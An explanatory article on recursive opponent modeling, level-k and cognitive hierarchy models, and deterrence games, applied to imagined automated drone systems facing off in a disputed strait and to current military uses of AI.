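# Recursive opponent modeling and level-k reasoning between strategic AI agents

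## Two decision systems that must predict each other

In recursive opponent modeling, an agent predicts an opponent that is itself predicting the agent. It belongs to game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. It matters for AI because software increasingly chooses its actions by forecasting what another decision-maker, often another piece of software, will do. One well-known way to keep these predictions from nesting endlessly is level-k reasoning, in which each agent assumes that its opponent thinks exactly one step less far than it does. Some of the early theory came out of the Cold War and the worry that two nuclear powers might reason their way into a war that neither wanted.

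Suppose two rival states have each given an automated system command of the drones around a disputed strait. The sensors refresh every second, and a clash could be over before anyone in either capital could respond. System A can send its drones forward or keep them where they are. If B's drones stay put, going forward wins the strait with almost no losses. If B's drones also come forward, there is a collision and probably a war. A therefore needs a way to predict B, called an opponent model. In *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents*, Albrecht and Stone (2018) define an opponent model as a function that takes in part of the observed history of an interaction and returns a prediction about the other agent, such as its next action, its goal or its general type.

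B also has an opponent model. B's next move depends on its forecast of A, so A cannot predict the move without predicting that forecast. The forecast depends in turn on what B thinks A predicts about B, and so on. Nothing in the situation determines where A should stop, yet the stopping point affects A's choice. A might decide to advance because it expects B to stay put, then reason one layer further, conclude that B has anticipated this and will advance, and decide to stay put instead.

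In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Thomas Schelling (1980) describes an armed householder confronting an armed burglar. Both would be happy for the burglar to leave quietly. But the burglar may shoot because he thinks the householder is about to shoot, or because he thinks the householder expects him to. Each round of this reasoning ("so he thinks we shall; so he will; so we must") might strengthen a temptation that was at first too small to make either man shoot.

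Schelling first tried to model mutual fear of attack as a series of probabilities. Let P₁ be the probability that the other side wants to attack regardless, P₂ the probability that the other side believes this of us, P₃ the probability that it thinks we believe it of them, and so on. The chance of an attack is then 1 − (1 − P₁)(1 − P₂)(1 − P₃)… If every term were 5%, twenty layers would bring the chance to 64%, and there is no reason to stop at twenty. Schelling dropped the formula because each term has to be guessed separately, and knowing the first three doesn't help estimate the fourth. A usable theory needs a rule that produces all the layers from a few known facts, and the main theories of the subject are competing proposals for that rule.

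### Deterrence, credibility and equilibrium

Deterrence means getting a would-be attacker to believe that the costs of an attack will outweigh its benefits (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026, *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*). It is mutual when each side holds back for that reason. Deterrence depends on how much harm the other side thinks it would suffer and how likely it thinks that harm is, and Jervis, in *Deterrence and Perception*, points out that it can misfire when the two sides differ about either. A state that wants to deter an opponent is therefore trying to influence the opponent's model of it, which the state did not build and probably cannot inspect.

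Zagare's *Perfect Deterrence Theory* calls a threat *capable* if it would hurt its target enough that the target would rather keep the status quo than see it carried out. A threat is *credible* if carrying it out would be rational when the time came, which requires that the threatening side prefer a fight to giving in. *Resolve* is how much a side would suffer before it gave in. An opponent has to estimate resolve to judge credibility, usually from the outside.

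In game theory, a *best response* is the action with the highest expected payoff, given a prediction of the opponent's action. A *pure strategy* picks one action for certain, while a *mixed strategy* picks among actions at random with fixed probabilities. A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies, one per player, in which each is a best response to the others. At an equilibrium, the regress of predictions ends because every player predicts the others' strategies correctly and nobody can gain by changing only their own. The definition doesn't specify how players reach an equilibrium, or which one they will reach if there are several.

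### The standoff game and the surprise-attack game

Two small games carry most of what follows. In each cell the first number is A's payoff and the second is B's.

| Standoff game | B holds | B presses |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds** | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| **A presses** | 1, −1 | −10, −10 |

| Surprise-attack game | B waits | B strikes |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 0, 0 | −10, −1 |
| **A strikes** | −1, −10 | −5, −5 |

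The strait standoff has the structure of the game Chicken. If the opponent holds, pressing yields 1 and holding yields 0, so the best response is to press. If the opponent presses, holding yields −1 and pressing yields −10, so the best response is to hold. The game has two pure equilibria, each with one side pressing and the other holding. Mutual holding is not an equilibrium, since either side could do better by pressing.

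There is also a mixed equilibrium. Let p be the probability that B presses. Pressing then gives A an expected payoff of (1 − p) × 1 + p × (−10) = 1 − 11p, and holding gives −p. The two are equal when p = 0.1, which leaves A with no preference. A should press if p is lower and hold if it is higher. The game is symmetric, so in this equilibrium each side presses 10% of the time. Both hold in 81% of encounters, exactly one presses in 18%, and both press in 1%. Over a hundred independent encounters, the chance that both press at least once is about 63%.

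Each side's 10% chance of pressing depends on the *opponent's* payoffs, because each presses just often enough to leave the other indifferent. If the payoff from disaster were −100 instead of −10, each would press 1% of the time and the two would collide once in ten thousand encounters. This resembles a claim that Zagare attributes to Kenneth Waltz and other "structural" theorists of deterrence, that the probability of war between nuclear rivals goes to zero as its cost rises. But no cost, however large, makes mutual holding an equilibrium. Once B has pressed, A loses 10 by pressing back and only 1 by holding, so A's threat is capable but not credible. Zagare objects that classical deterrence theory, with Chicken as its model, can explain a long peace only by assuming that states are rational when being deterred and irrational when making threats.

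In the surprise-attack game, striking an opponent who is waiting yields −1, while peace yields 0. Being struck while waiting yields −10, and striking at the same moment yields −5. Each action is the best response to itself, so there are two pure equilibria, one peaceful and one a war. If q is the probability that the opponent strikes, striking yields an expected −1 − 4q and waiting yields −10q, so striking is better once q exceeds 1/6. (There is also a mixed equilibrium at q = 1/6, but the number matters here mostly as a threshold.) The threat to fight is credible because −5 is better than −10, but the same preference makes it reasonable for a side that fears an attack to strike first.

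Expecting the opponent to be aggressive makes aggression less attractive in the standoff game and more attractive in the surprise-attack game. In the standoff game, pressing has an expected payoff 1 − 10p higher than holding, where p is the probability that the opponent presses, so the actions are *strategic substitutes*. In the surprise-attack game, striking has an expected payoff 6q − 1 higher than waiting, where q is the probability that the opponent strikes, so the actions are *strategic complements*.

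*The Hobbesian Trap* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2011) uses one payoff table to cover both the surprise-attack game and the standoff game. Aggression lowers a player's payoff by c. Catching a peaceful opponent off guard adds a gain μ, and a peaceful player caught that way loses d. Baliga and Sjöström identify μ with greed and d with fear. If the opponent is aggressive with probability p, the expected payoff from aggression exceeds that from restraint by μ − c + p(d − μ). The sign of d − μ therefore determines whether a higher p makes aggression more or less attractive. The surprise-attack game has c = 5, μ = 4 and d = 10, so fear outweighs greed. The standoff game has c = 10, μ = 11 and d = 1, so greed outweighs fear.

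This distinction is the one that matters for deterrence. A state that makes itself look more dangerous gains in the standoff game, because the opponent's best response is to back off, but in the surprise-attack game the same display can provoke an attack. In a real crisis, the two sides have to judge for themselves which game they are in, and they may disagree.

### Settling, learning and peace

Discussions of mutual prediction tend to run together three questions that have different answers.

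One question is whether reasoning before a single encounter reaches a point where further layers no longer change the choice. An extra layer confirms the previous choice in the surprise-attack game but reverses it in the standoff game. Schelling found conditions under which the higher layers make no difference. He gave each side a known probability of attacking irrationally or by accident, and asked whether mutual fear would multiply it. With his payoffs (1 for peace, 0.5 for a successful surprise, −0.5 for its victim, 0 if both attack), both sides chose restraint when the probability was 20% on each side, and both attacked when it was above 50% on either side, with no intermediate outcome. The same test puts the limit at one in six in the surprise-attack game. Below that limit, the chance of an unprovoked attack doesn't justify attacking first, and above it that chance is reason enough,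 so fears about the other side's fears change nothing in either case.

This result depends heavily on both sides knowing the probabilities and knowing that the other knows them. It also assumes that each side makes a decision. Schelling recovered the spiral by letting each side respond to fear with a change in its likelihood of attacking, and he used a warning system as his example. The more a side expects an attack, the less evidence it requires before retaliating, and the more often it mistakes something harmless, such as a seagull, for a bomber. The other side observes this and requires less evidence too. Depending on the numbers, the two adjustments either stabilize or keep growing. An automated alarm with an adjustable threshold fits that model rather better than a cabinet's deliberations do.

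Two learning agents may each reason their way to a firm choice in every encounter, yet their choices may still drift from one encounter to the next. A learning agent revises its opponent model from what it has seen, perhaps just by counting how often the opponent pressed. Albrecht and Stone note that early modeling methods assumed an opponent with fixed behavior, to avoid the difficulty of tracking change. That assumption fails when the opponent also builds models and acts on them, because each agent's revisions can change the behavior the other is trying to predict.

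Neither kind of settling guarantees a peaceful outcome. In Baliga and Sjöström's model, each side knows its own cost of aggression but not the opponent's. Suppose that μ = 1, d = 10, and costs are spread evenly between 0 and 9. Players with costs below 1, who make up one player in nine, attack whatever the opponent does. The risk of meeting one of them makes attack the better choice for anyone with a cost below 2. That in turn makes it better for anyone below 3, and each further step of reasoning adds another ninth of the population until everybody attacks. The reasoning therefore settles on war, although eight players in nine would have kept the peace with an opponent they could trust. Baliga and Sjöström show that costless messages before the choice can undo most of the damage, provided that the committed aggressors are rare enough. In the standoff game, by contrast, the only wholly peaceful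 outcome is not an equilibrium.

### What AI does in military decisions now

The two systems in the strait are invented. In the uses that militaries describe, AI sits between the sensors and a human commander. In its January 2026 AI strategy, the US Department of War (2026) ordered seven fast-moving projects. One covers AI agents for battle management "from campaign planning to kill chain execution." Another, Project Grant, is meant to turn deterrence from static postures into "dynamic pressure with interpretable results." In a section titled "Speed Wins", the department writes that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment."

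The battle-management project, Agent Network, started in June 2026. Its agents scan intelligence and operational systems and give commanders options within seconds, but the system does not autonomously select or strike targets, according to the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*. DefenseScoop reported similar remarks that Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads US forces in the Middle East, made during the 2026 war with Iran. He said AI tools cut work that once took hours or days to seconds, but humans would always make the final decision on what to shoot and when.

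Wargames come closer to the pure case of two decision systems that must predict each other. *How AI Will Change the Way the Air Force Does Wargames* (Losey, 2026) reports that the US Air Force plans to use AI for both its own side and the simulated enemy. It has asked industry for agents that can play against each other as well as against people. A Marine Corps tournament scheduled for December 2026 to April 2027 sets human players against an AI built on computational game theory. The organizers' announcement, quoted in *Military service members to square off against AI in 'Mindgame' tournament* (Harper, 2026), describes a form of opponent modeling, in which the AI "anticipates opponent actions" and adjusts as the game unfolds. Researchers have also put language models in charge of both sides of simulated crises.

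Two fully automated opponents are still a considerable way off, especially where nuclear weapons are concerned. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites assurances from several nations that may weigh against handing launch decisions to AI, though it is less confident about all the nuclear powers. But the human in the chain may contribute less than the official language implies. In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) reviewed 240 documented testing practices and concluded that their results do not justify broad claims about how such agents will behave in the field. They also warn that delegation between agents leaves an operator less time to step in, and that an operator's mere presence does not establish oversight. *AGAMOTTO* (2026), which describes a planning aid for small units, predicts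 that AI will drive the decisions of both friend and enemy as the time to decide shrinks. If two commanders each have seconds to approve what their software recommends, and mostly approve it, the contest is in practice between the two systems' recommendations.

Financial markets already have automated systems on every side. In the Flash Crash of 2010, high-frequency trading algorithms rapidly passed falling securities among themselves. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law at the University of Pennsylvania treats the crash as a warning for military AI, because responses that each looked reasonable combined into a collapse, though it grants that the definitive cause is still unclear. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* lists the military counterpart, "flash wars", among the feared effects of AI on deterrence. No such war has happened, and the Pentagon's institutions for autonomous fighting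 are still taking shape. On 2 December 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reported on plans for a command that the defense secretary had proposed two months earlier.

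## How level-k and cognitive hierarchy models end the regress

Schelling gave up on his series of probabilities because every layer needed its own guess. A level-k model needs only one guess, about how someone would act without considering the opponent's reasoning. The other layers are calculated from it.

That one guess is called level-0. In the strait, a level-0 player might toss a coin to decide whether to send its drones forward or keep them back. A level-1 player assumes its opponent is level-0 and plays the best response. A level-2 player assumes its opponent is level-1, and in general a level-k player best-responds to an opponent it assumes is exactly one level below it. Crawford, Costa-Gomes and Iriberri (2012), in *Structural Models of Nonequilibrium Strategic Thinking*, point out that level-0 players need not exist. Level-0 may only be a level-1 player's idea of the opponent.

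A level-k player's chain of predictions ends after k steps, but players can be wrong about each other. If two level-2 players meet, each wrongly assumes the other is level-1. In a Nash equilibrium, all players predict each other correctly, but finding one requires searching for strategies that are best responses to each other. A level-k player only has to calculate forward from an assumed level-0 strategy.

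The standard illustration is a guessing game in which everyone names a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average wins. If level-0 players pick at random, their average is 50, so a level-1 player names two-thirds of that, or 33.3. A level-2 player expects everyone else to say 33.3 and names 22.2, a level-3 player names 14.8, and a level-k player names 50 × (2/3)^k. (This ignores the small effect of a player's own number on the average.) As k increases, the guesses approach 0, which is the only Nash equilibrium, because if everyone named the same positive number, anyone could win by going slightly lower. Choices don't always approach an equilibrium as the level rises. In the standoff game, they alternate between holding and pressing.

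### A mixture of lower levels

A level-3 player in this model believes that everybody else is level-2, which is an odd thing to believe about a crowd. Camerer, Ho and Chong (2004), in *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games*, let each player best-respond to a mixture of all the levels below its own. They assume that the share of players at level k follows a Poisson distribution:

f(k) = e^(−t) t^k / k!

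Here t is the average number of reasoning steps in the population. The share of people at level k is t/k times the share at the level below, and this ratio shrinks as k grows. Camerer and colleagues chose this form because each further step strains working memory more, so fewer and fewer people should take it.

A level-k player knows the relative sizes of the groups below it but ignores everyone at its own level or higher. It rescales the lower shares so that they add up to one. Its belief that a given opponent is at level h, for any h below k, is therefore f(h) / [f(0) + f(1) + … + f(k − 1)]. With t = 1.5, the two-thirds game comes out like this:

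| Level | Share of players | Beliefs about the others | Guess, cognitive hierarchy | Guess, level-k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22.3% | none | 50 on average | 50 on average |
| 1 | 33.5% | all level-0 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| 2 | 25.1% | 40% level-0, 60% level-1 | 26.7 | 22.2 |
| 3 | 12.6% | 28% level-0, 41% level-1, 31% level-2 | 23.9 | 14.8 |
| 4 | 4.7% | 24% level-0, 36% level-1, 27% level-2, 13% level-3 | 22.8 | 9.9 |

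The level-2 player, for example, expects an average of 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 33.3 = 40 and guesses two-thirds of that. The whole population averages about 33.5, so the winning number is about 22.3, which the guesses in the fourth column approach. As a player's level rises, its beliefs become more accurate in the cognitive hierarchy model but less accurate in the level-k model, because hardly anyone is at the high level that a level-k player expects.

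Crawford and colleagues think the difference matters little in practice, because people above level-3 are rare. It would matter for software, since a level-20 program would name 0.015 under level-k and 22.3 under cognitive hierarchy. When t = 1.5, the Poisson formula sets the share of level-0 players at 22%, but Crawford and colleagues note that studies that estimate the shares without this constraint usually find almost no level-0 players.

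### How people play

*Unraveling in Guessing Games* (Nagel, 1995) reports experiments with groups of 15 to 18 people and a prize of 20 Deutschmarks, then about $13. Sixty-seven subjects played the two-thirds version. Their first guesses averaged 36.7, and nobody chose 0. Almost half the guesses were close to 33 or 22, with few in between, and fewer than one in ten were at level-3 or higher. The best choice would have been about 25, so people who guessed near 22, the level-2 choice, were close to optimal. When Nagel changed the multiplier to one-half, the clusters moved toward 25 and 12.5, as the model predicts.

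The groups played four rounds and saw the results after each. In one session the average fell from 39.7 to 28.6, then 20.2, then 16.7. Nagel found that the most common depth of reasoning stayed at two steps when measured from the previous round's average instead of from 50. People were mostly taking the same two steps from a lower starting point, rather than learning to reason more deeply.

One guess per person reveals little about the rule behind it. Someone could also reach 22 by ruling out every number above 67 as senseless and then assuming that the others choose at random from what remains. Dale Stahl and Paul Wilson collected more evidence on each subject by using 10 or 12 different games, each with three actions per player, and giving no feedback between games. Crawford and colleagues report that in the 1994 study, Stahl and Wilson could classify 35 of 40 people with some confidence,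 18 of them as level-2, 8 as level-1 and 9 as equilibrium players. In 1995 they ran a similar experiment but added more types to their statistical model, including a "worldly" player who best-responds to a mixture of level-1 and equilibrium players. This time they found 17 worldly players and only one level-2 player. Crawford and colleagues suspect that the worldly type, which has several adjustable parameters, was fitting noise. Either way, a person's estimated level can depend on which types the analyst includes in the model.

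Costa-Gomes and Crawford (2006), in *Cognition and Behavior in Two-Person Guessing Games*, avoided much of this problem by using 16 games in which each level produces a different series of guesses. Suppose that you must guess between 300 and 500, and you earn more the closer you come to 0.7 times your opponent's guess. Your opponent must guess between 100 and 900 and aims for 1.5 times yours. A level-1 player expects 500, the middle of the opponent's range, and guesses 350. A level-2 player expects a level-1 opponent to guess 600 and so guesses 420. A level-3 player guesses 367.5, and the equilibrium guess is 500. Of the 88 subjects, 43 matched one type's guesses exactly in at least seven of the games. Twenty of them were level-1, 12 level-2, 3 level-3 and 8 equilibrium players. Such a series seems very unlikely to occur by accident. But after a stricter test the experimenters left 33 of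 the 88 unclassified, mostly because those people's guesses had no discernible pattern.

In Arad and Rubinstein's *The 11–20 Money Request Game* (2012), two players each ask for between 11 and 20 shekels and receive what they ask for. A player who asks for exactly one shekel less than the other gets 20 more. The obvious request is 20, the best response to 20 is 19, the best response to 19 is 18, and so on. Of 108 economics students at Tel Aviv University, 74% chose 17, 18 or 19, which correspond to levels 3, 2 and 1. In equilibrium, only 45% of players would choose those numbers and half would ask for 15 or 16, which only 7% of the students did.

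The students may have stopped at 17 because each further step costs a guaranteed shekel. Arad and Rubinstein tested this with 53 students by paying a flat 17 shekels for any choice below 20, plus the same bonus for undercutting the other player by one. These students reasoned no further, and their most common choice was 19. Lindner and Sutter, in *Level-k reasoning and time pressure in the 11-20 money request game*, found that repeated play didn't deepen the reasoning much either. Time pressure brought choices closer to equilibrium, but they suspect this was a coincidence. Arad and Rubinstein designed the game to prompt level-k reasoning, so its results are better evidence of how far people go once they start than of how often they reason this way.

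### Where the models do better than equilibrium

Camerer and colleagues fitted their model to 24 sets of guessing-game data and found an average t of 1.61 and a median of 1.30. Sixty estimates from other games had a median of 1.55, and the researchers suggest 1.5 as a working figure for a new game. Estimates vary widely, with 1.0 for a group of company chief executives and 3.7 for a group of game theorists.

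In games where equilibrium predicts a single action, its forecast of the share of people who would choose an action was often off by more than 50 percentage points. In those cases, the cognitive hierarchy forecast was usually off by less than 20. The improvement was small in games with a mixed equilibrium.

Camerer and colleagues also calculated how much a player would have earned by best-responding to each theory's forecast, and compared this with what the subjects earned and what someone who knew the real frequencies could have earned. With t estimated from other experiments, the cognitive hierarchy model captured between 17% and 71% of the available gain, depending on the data set. Equilibrium captured at most 39%, and in one data set a player would have lost money by relying on it. An agent trying to do well against people should therefore not assume that they are in equilibrium.

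The cognitive hierarchy model can also give a single prediction in games with two equilibria. Suppose that cooperating pays 1 if everyone cooperates and nothing otherwise, while playing safe always pays 0.4. Like the surprise-attack game, this game has a good equilibrium and a bad one. A level-1 player with one partner sees a 50% chance that the partner will cooperate, and so cooperates. With two partners, the chance that both cooperate is 25%, so the player plays safe. Higher levels make the same choices, and at t = 1.5 the model predicts 89% cooperation in pairs and 89% safe play in groups of three. In experiments, larger groups do end up in the bad equilibrium more often.

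Equilibrium also predicts behavior well in some first encounters. In a market-entry game, each player wants to enter only if few others do, much as in the standoff game but with many players. Entry rises with market size about as equilibrium predicts, even when the players have no practice and cannot communicate. Daniel Kahneman wrote that "to a psychologist, it looks like magic." In the cognitive hierarchy model, this happens because higher-level players enter where they expect the lower levels to leave room, almost as if they were moving second. The model also accounts for the small departures from equilibrium. Too many people enter small markets because level-0 players enter half the time, whatever the market's size.

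The model clearly fails in three of Stahl and Wilson's games, where many people chose the equilibrium action although no number of reasoning steps from a random start leads to it. Its best fit in those games was to treat everyone as choosing at random.

All these results are about first encounters. Crawford (2024), in *Strategic Thinking*, distinguishes two reasons to expect an equilibrium. People who have played very similar games before can learn what others do, and their choices often settle into an equilibrium without any strategic thinking. In a new situation, they would have to reason their way to one, and even someone who can follow the argument may doubt that others can. Level-k models are meant for new situations, such as the first meeting between two military systems that had trained only against copies of themselves.

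### What a measured level can predict

There is only weak evidence that a player's level is a stable trait that carries over from one game to another. Sotiris Georganas, Paul Healy and Roberto Weber had the same people play some of the two-person guessing games and a set of new "undercutting" games. According to Crawford and colleagues, level-k models worked within each family of games, but people's estimated levels were only moderately correlated between the two. They attribute part of this to simplified instructions and the lack of a comprehension test. Another experiment in their survey, which compared a guessing game with a game of hide-and-seek, found only a weak correlation. A level estimated in a wargame may therefore be of little use for predicting how the same opponent would act in a real crisis.

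Predictions also depend on the choice of level-0. In the surprise-attack game, a level-0 player that decides by coin toss strikes half the time, well above the one-in-six threshold, so level-1 strikes, and so does every level after it. If level-0 strikes one time in ten, every higher level waits. The model therefore predicts either certain war or certain peace, depending on an assumption about level-0 players, who may not exist.

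Laboratory experiments offer some support for a random level-0. Costa-Gomes and Crawford's exact matches assume one, and so many people are unlikely to have fit by chance. Crawford and colleagues also describe an experiment in which pairs of teammates discussed a guessing game before choosing. More than half the subjects reasoned from some naive starting point, and most, but not all, of those started from random play. Estimates of players' levels can be badly wrong when the game has no natural starting point. One analysis of a hide-and-seek game found many level-3 and level-4 players. But Arad and Rubinstein note that when Stefan Penczynski examined subjects' arguments in the same game, he found no common starting point, and only a few people went beyond two steps.

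Liu and Ziegler (2025), in *Reasoning about Bounded Reasoning*, prove that level-k reasoning predicts little without an agreed level-0. If we assume only that each player expects a lower-level opponent, and allow any level-0 behavior, the possible predictions include every action that is a best response to some belief, even at high levels. In both the standoff game and the surprise-attack game, no actions are ruled out.

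An opponent's level may also become clearer as a game goes on. Lin (2022), in *Cognitive Hierarchies in Multi-Stage Games of Incomplete Information*, applies an extension of the cognitive hierarchy, developed with Thomas Palfrey, in which players revise their beliefs about each other's levels after every move. His test case is the dirty faces game, in which two players each see the other's face but not their own, and both hear that at least one face is dirty. In each round, a player can claim to have a dirty face or wait. Suppose both faces are dirty. If mine were clean, you would have known that yours was dirty and said so in the first round, so I can infer from your silence that mine is dirty too. In equilibrium, both players therefore claim to have a dirty face in the second round.

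A level-1 player can't draw this conclusion because it thinks the other player acts at random, so it learns nothing from silence. A level-2 player takes silence as partial evidence and may need several rounds of it. Higher-level players generally work out the truth sooner. When Lin refitted data from an earlier experiment, the version with updating fit significantly better than the original cognitive hierarchy model, and about as well as a rival model in which players have consistent beliefs but choose with some error.

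### Limited ability or beliefs about others

A person who stops at level-2 may be unable to think further, or may be able to but expect the opponent to stop at level-1. The choice is the same in both cases, and Liu and Ziegler argue that level-k models, as usually written, cannot distinguish between the two.

Liu and Ziegler's own model separates the number of reasoning steps a player can carry out from the player's level, which describes only what it believes about its opponent. They show that acting as level-k requires the ability to reason at least k steps, but the model allows even a level-2 player to be capable of reasoning forever. On this reading, a measured level is only a lower bound on someone's ability. They conclude that experimenters can treat the levels they estimate as beliefs about opponents, without inferring hard limits on thinking.

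Researchers haven't settled whether people stop at low levels because of their beliefs about others or because of limits on their own ability. Arad and Rubinstein favor beliefs, since each step in their game is trivially easy and students still stopped at three. Crawford and colleagues lean the same way but call the evidence inconclusive. When experimenters in studies they describe asked people what they expected their opponents to do, most predicted level-1 play, and then most of them played at level 1 themselves. If beliefs alone determined the level, those people should have played at level 2. Ability seems to matter as well. Lin cites experiments in which people failed to reason through the dirty faces game even when their partners were fully rational robots. Low expectations of others can't easily explain that if the subjects believed what they were told about the robots. Both causes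 probably contribute, in proportions that vary with the game.

Whether ability or beliefs set a player's level matters in practice for a machine that can compute a thousand steps as easily as two. If ability sets the level, faster hardware raises it, and a very fast level-k program in Nagel's experiment would have chosen a number close to 0 and lost to the people who chose 25. If beliefs set the level, the program reasons one step beyond the level it assigns to its opponent, and extra computing power alone doesn't change that.

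Its level could then change overnight. Suppose system A has always played at level-1 because it took system B to be simple, and A's operators then learn that B has been upgraded. A might move to level-2 with no change to its own hardware or code. In the standoff game where level-0 tosses a coin, A would switch from holding to pressing. An opponent that had concluded from A's record that A could reason no deeper would be unprepared. Likewise, the levels that researchers have estimated for language models may not be the deepest those models can reach.

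Level-k and cognitive hierarchy models end the regress by having every player assume that its opponent reasons less deeply than it does. Camerer and colleagues defend this assumption with psychological evidence that people are persistently overconfident about their relative skill. That evidence doesn't justify the assumption for two copies of the same program, and if each knows what the other is, the assumption is false. Once a player allows for opponents at its own level, its beliefs about them have to match what it would do itself, which brings back the search for mutually confirming strategies that the levels were meant to avoid.

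## When iterated reasoning settles and when it cycles

A long chain of best responses may settle on strategies that are best responses to each other, but it can also cycle around them forever or move steadily away. The outcome depends mostly on how strongly each side reacts to the other.

Suppose that both systems in the strait choose an alert level from 0 to 100, and that the best level for each is a straight-line function of the level it expects from the other:

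x′ = c + m x

Here x is the opponent's expected alert level and x′ is the best response to it. The constant c is the best response to an expected level of 0. The slope m is how much the best response changes for each extra point a system expects from the opponent. The alert levels are strategic complements if m is positive and strategic substitutes if it is negative.

Mathematicians call a level that is its own best response a *fixed point*. If both systems choose it, they are in a Nash equilibrium. Solving x* = c + m x* gives x* = c/(1 − m), and subtracting that equation from the rule above gives

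x′ − x* = m (x − x*)

So each best response multiplies the distance from the fixed point by m, and k of them multiply it by m^k. The distance shrinks if m is between −1 and 1, and grows if m is above 1 or below −1. If m is exactly 1, there is usually no fixed point, and the level moves by c each time. The same arithmetic applies whether the k steps are layers of reasoning before a single choice or rounds in which each system reacts to what the other has just done.

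| Best response | Fixed point | Start | Successive levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 + 0.5x | 20 | 50 | 35, 27.5, 23.8, 21.9, 20.9 |
| 90 − 0.8x | 50 | 0 | 90, 18, 75.6, 29.5, 66.4 |
| −5 + 1.2x | 25 | 50 | 55, 61, 68.2, 76.8, 87.2, 99.6, 100 |

With a slope of 0.5, each step halves the remaining distance to the fixed point, so a system that reasons five steps ends up within a point of one that reasons fifty. The two-thirds guessing game also converges, with intercept c = 0 and slope m = 2/3.

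With a slope of −0.8, the choices at successive levels alternate above and below 50. They converge to 50, but take 18 steps to come within one point of it. A level-1 system would choose 90 and a level-2 system 18, so one extra step makes a large difference at the depths people usually reach.

With a slope of 1.2, the levels move away from 25 and reach the ceiling of 100 at the seventh step. From a start of 20, they would have reached the floor of 0 at the ninth. They stop at either end because the best response would be 115 to 100 and −5 to 0, both outside the scale. There are therefore three equilibria, at 0, 25 and 100, and the levels reach 25 only if they start there.

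If the two sides have different slopes, A's response to B's response to A multiplies the distance by the product of the slopes, so the process converges if that product is between −1 and 1. A system with a slope of 1.5 therefore converges against one with a slope of 0.5, since the product is 0.75. Something similar holds for many players. *Structural Solutions For Additively Coupled Sum Constrained Games* (2010) studies users of shared communication channels and gives conditions under which best responses converge. The intuition is that weaker coupling between users makes convergence more likely.

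### The standoff game, level by level

The standoff game has only two actions, so the best response jumps from pressing to holding when the chance that the opponent presses rises above 10%. This jump acts like an infinitely steep slope, so further reasoning never damps the switching between the two actions.

If level-0 tosses a coin, a level-1 system expects its opponent to press half the time, so it holds. A level-2 system expects its opponent to hold, so it presses. A level-3 system expects its opponent to press, so it holds, and higher levels keep alternating, with odd levels holding and even levels pressing. A level-2 system that meets a level-1 system wins the strait, as it expected. But two level-2 systems collide, because each presses in the belief that the other will hold. In a population split evenly between levels 1 and 2, a quarter of all meetings would end in a collision, compared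 with 1% in the mixed equilibrium.

The alternation arises because both systems work through the same chain of reasoning at the same time. If A moved first and B could see the move, A would press, B would hold, and neither would want to change. A visible first move can therefore end a regress that more thinking would prolong, but the outcome favors whoever moved first.

In the cognitive hierarchy, where each player responds to a mixture of all the lower levels, the alternation may disappear. The table below uses an average depth of t = 1.5 and a level-0 player who tosses a coin. It also covers the case where each side loses only 4 in a collision instead of 10. Pressing then has an expected payoff of 1 − 5p and holding has −p, so pressing is better when p is below 25%.

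| | Collision costs 10 | Collision costs 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Press if p is below | 10% | 25% |
| Level-1 | expects 50%, holds | expects 50%, holds |
| Level-2 | expects 20%, holds | expects 20%, presses |
| Level-3 | expects 14%, holds | expects 45%, holds |
| Level-4 | expects 12%, holds | expects 39%, holds |
| Share of population pressing | 11% | 36% |
| Share pressing in mixed equilibrium | 10% | 25% |

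When the penalty for a collision is 10, all players above level 0 hold for fear of meeting a level-0 player who presses. The 11% who press are all level-0 players, who choose by coin toss. If real level-0 players hardly exist, as Crawford and colleagues concluded, almost nobody presses, and players hold because they mistakenly believe some opponents are reckless. When the penalty is 4, level-2 players decide that level-0 players are rare enough to risk pressing. Both sides then press in 13% of meetings, about twice the equilibrium rate.

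A population that reasons more deeply can also do worse. Consider the original game, with a collision cost of 10, when t rises to 2.5, which is within the range Camerer and colleagues estimated. Level-3 players put the chance of a press at 7.5%, so they press. About 25% of the population then presses, and collisions are roughly five times as common as at t = 1.5.

In these calculations, a worse disaster makes people more cautious. *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2019) finds that it can have the opposite effect when a challenger also chooses how much territory to demand. An opponent with more to lose from a conflict will concede more, so challenging becomes more attractive. The game has strategic substitutes, as in the standoff, when the losses from conflict are large, and strategic complements when those losses are small and the first-mover advantage is large.

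### The surprise-attack game, level by level

In the surprise-attack game, reasoning beyond level 1 doesn't change the agent's action. Every level above 0 strikes if level-0 strikes more than one time in six, and waits if level-0 strikes less often.

Mixed beliefs don't make the outcome less sensitive to level-0 behavior. With t = 1.5 and a level-0 that strikes 17% of the time, everyone above level-0 strikes, for an overall strike rate of 81%. If level-0 strikes 16% of the time, everyone above it waits and the overall rate is below 4%. An analyst who can't measure level-0 behavior to within a percentage point may be unable to tell which outcome the model predicts.

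### When suspicion compounds

Schelling had met the same kind of jump decades earlier, in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958). When both sides knew the chance of an irrational or accidental attack, his model produced either restraint or war, with nothing in between. The limit depends on how much surprise is worth. Let peace be worth 1, a successful surprise h, being surprised −h, and a simultaneous attack 0. Against an opponent that attacks irrationally with probability P and otherwise waits, waiting yields (1 − P) − Ph and attacking yields (1 − P)h. Waiting is better whenever

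P < 1 − h

With h = 0.5, a side can tolerate up to a 50% chance of an unprovoked attack, but if a successful surprise is worth 90% as much as peace, it can tolerate only a 10% chance. Schelling also tried a version in which the players take turns deciding, with each turn representing another cycle of suspicion, and the result was again all or nothing.

Suspicion did compound in Schelling's warning-system model, where each side observes the other's probability of attack and resets the sensitivity of its own alarm. His condition for a stable result is the same slope rule, that the product of the two response slopes is below 1.

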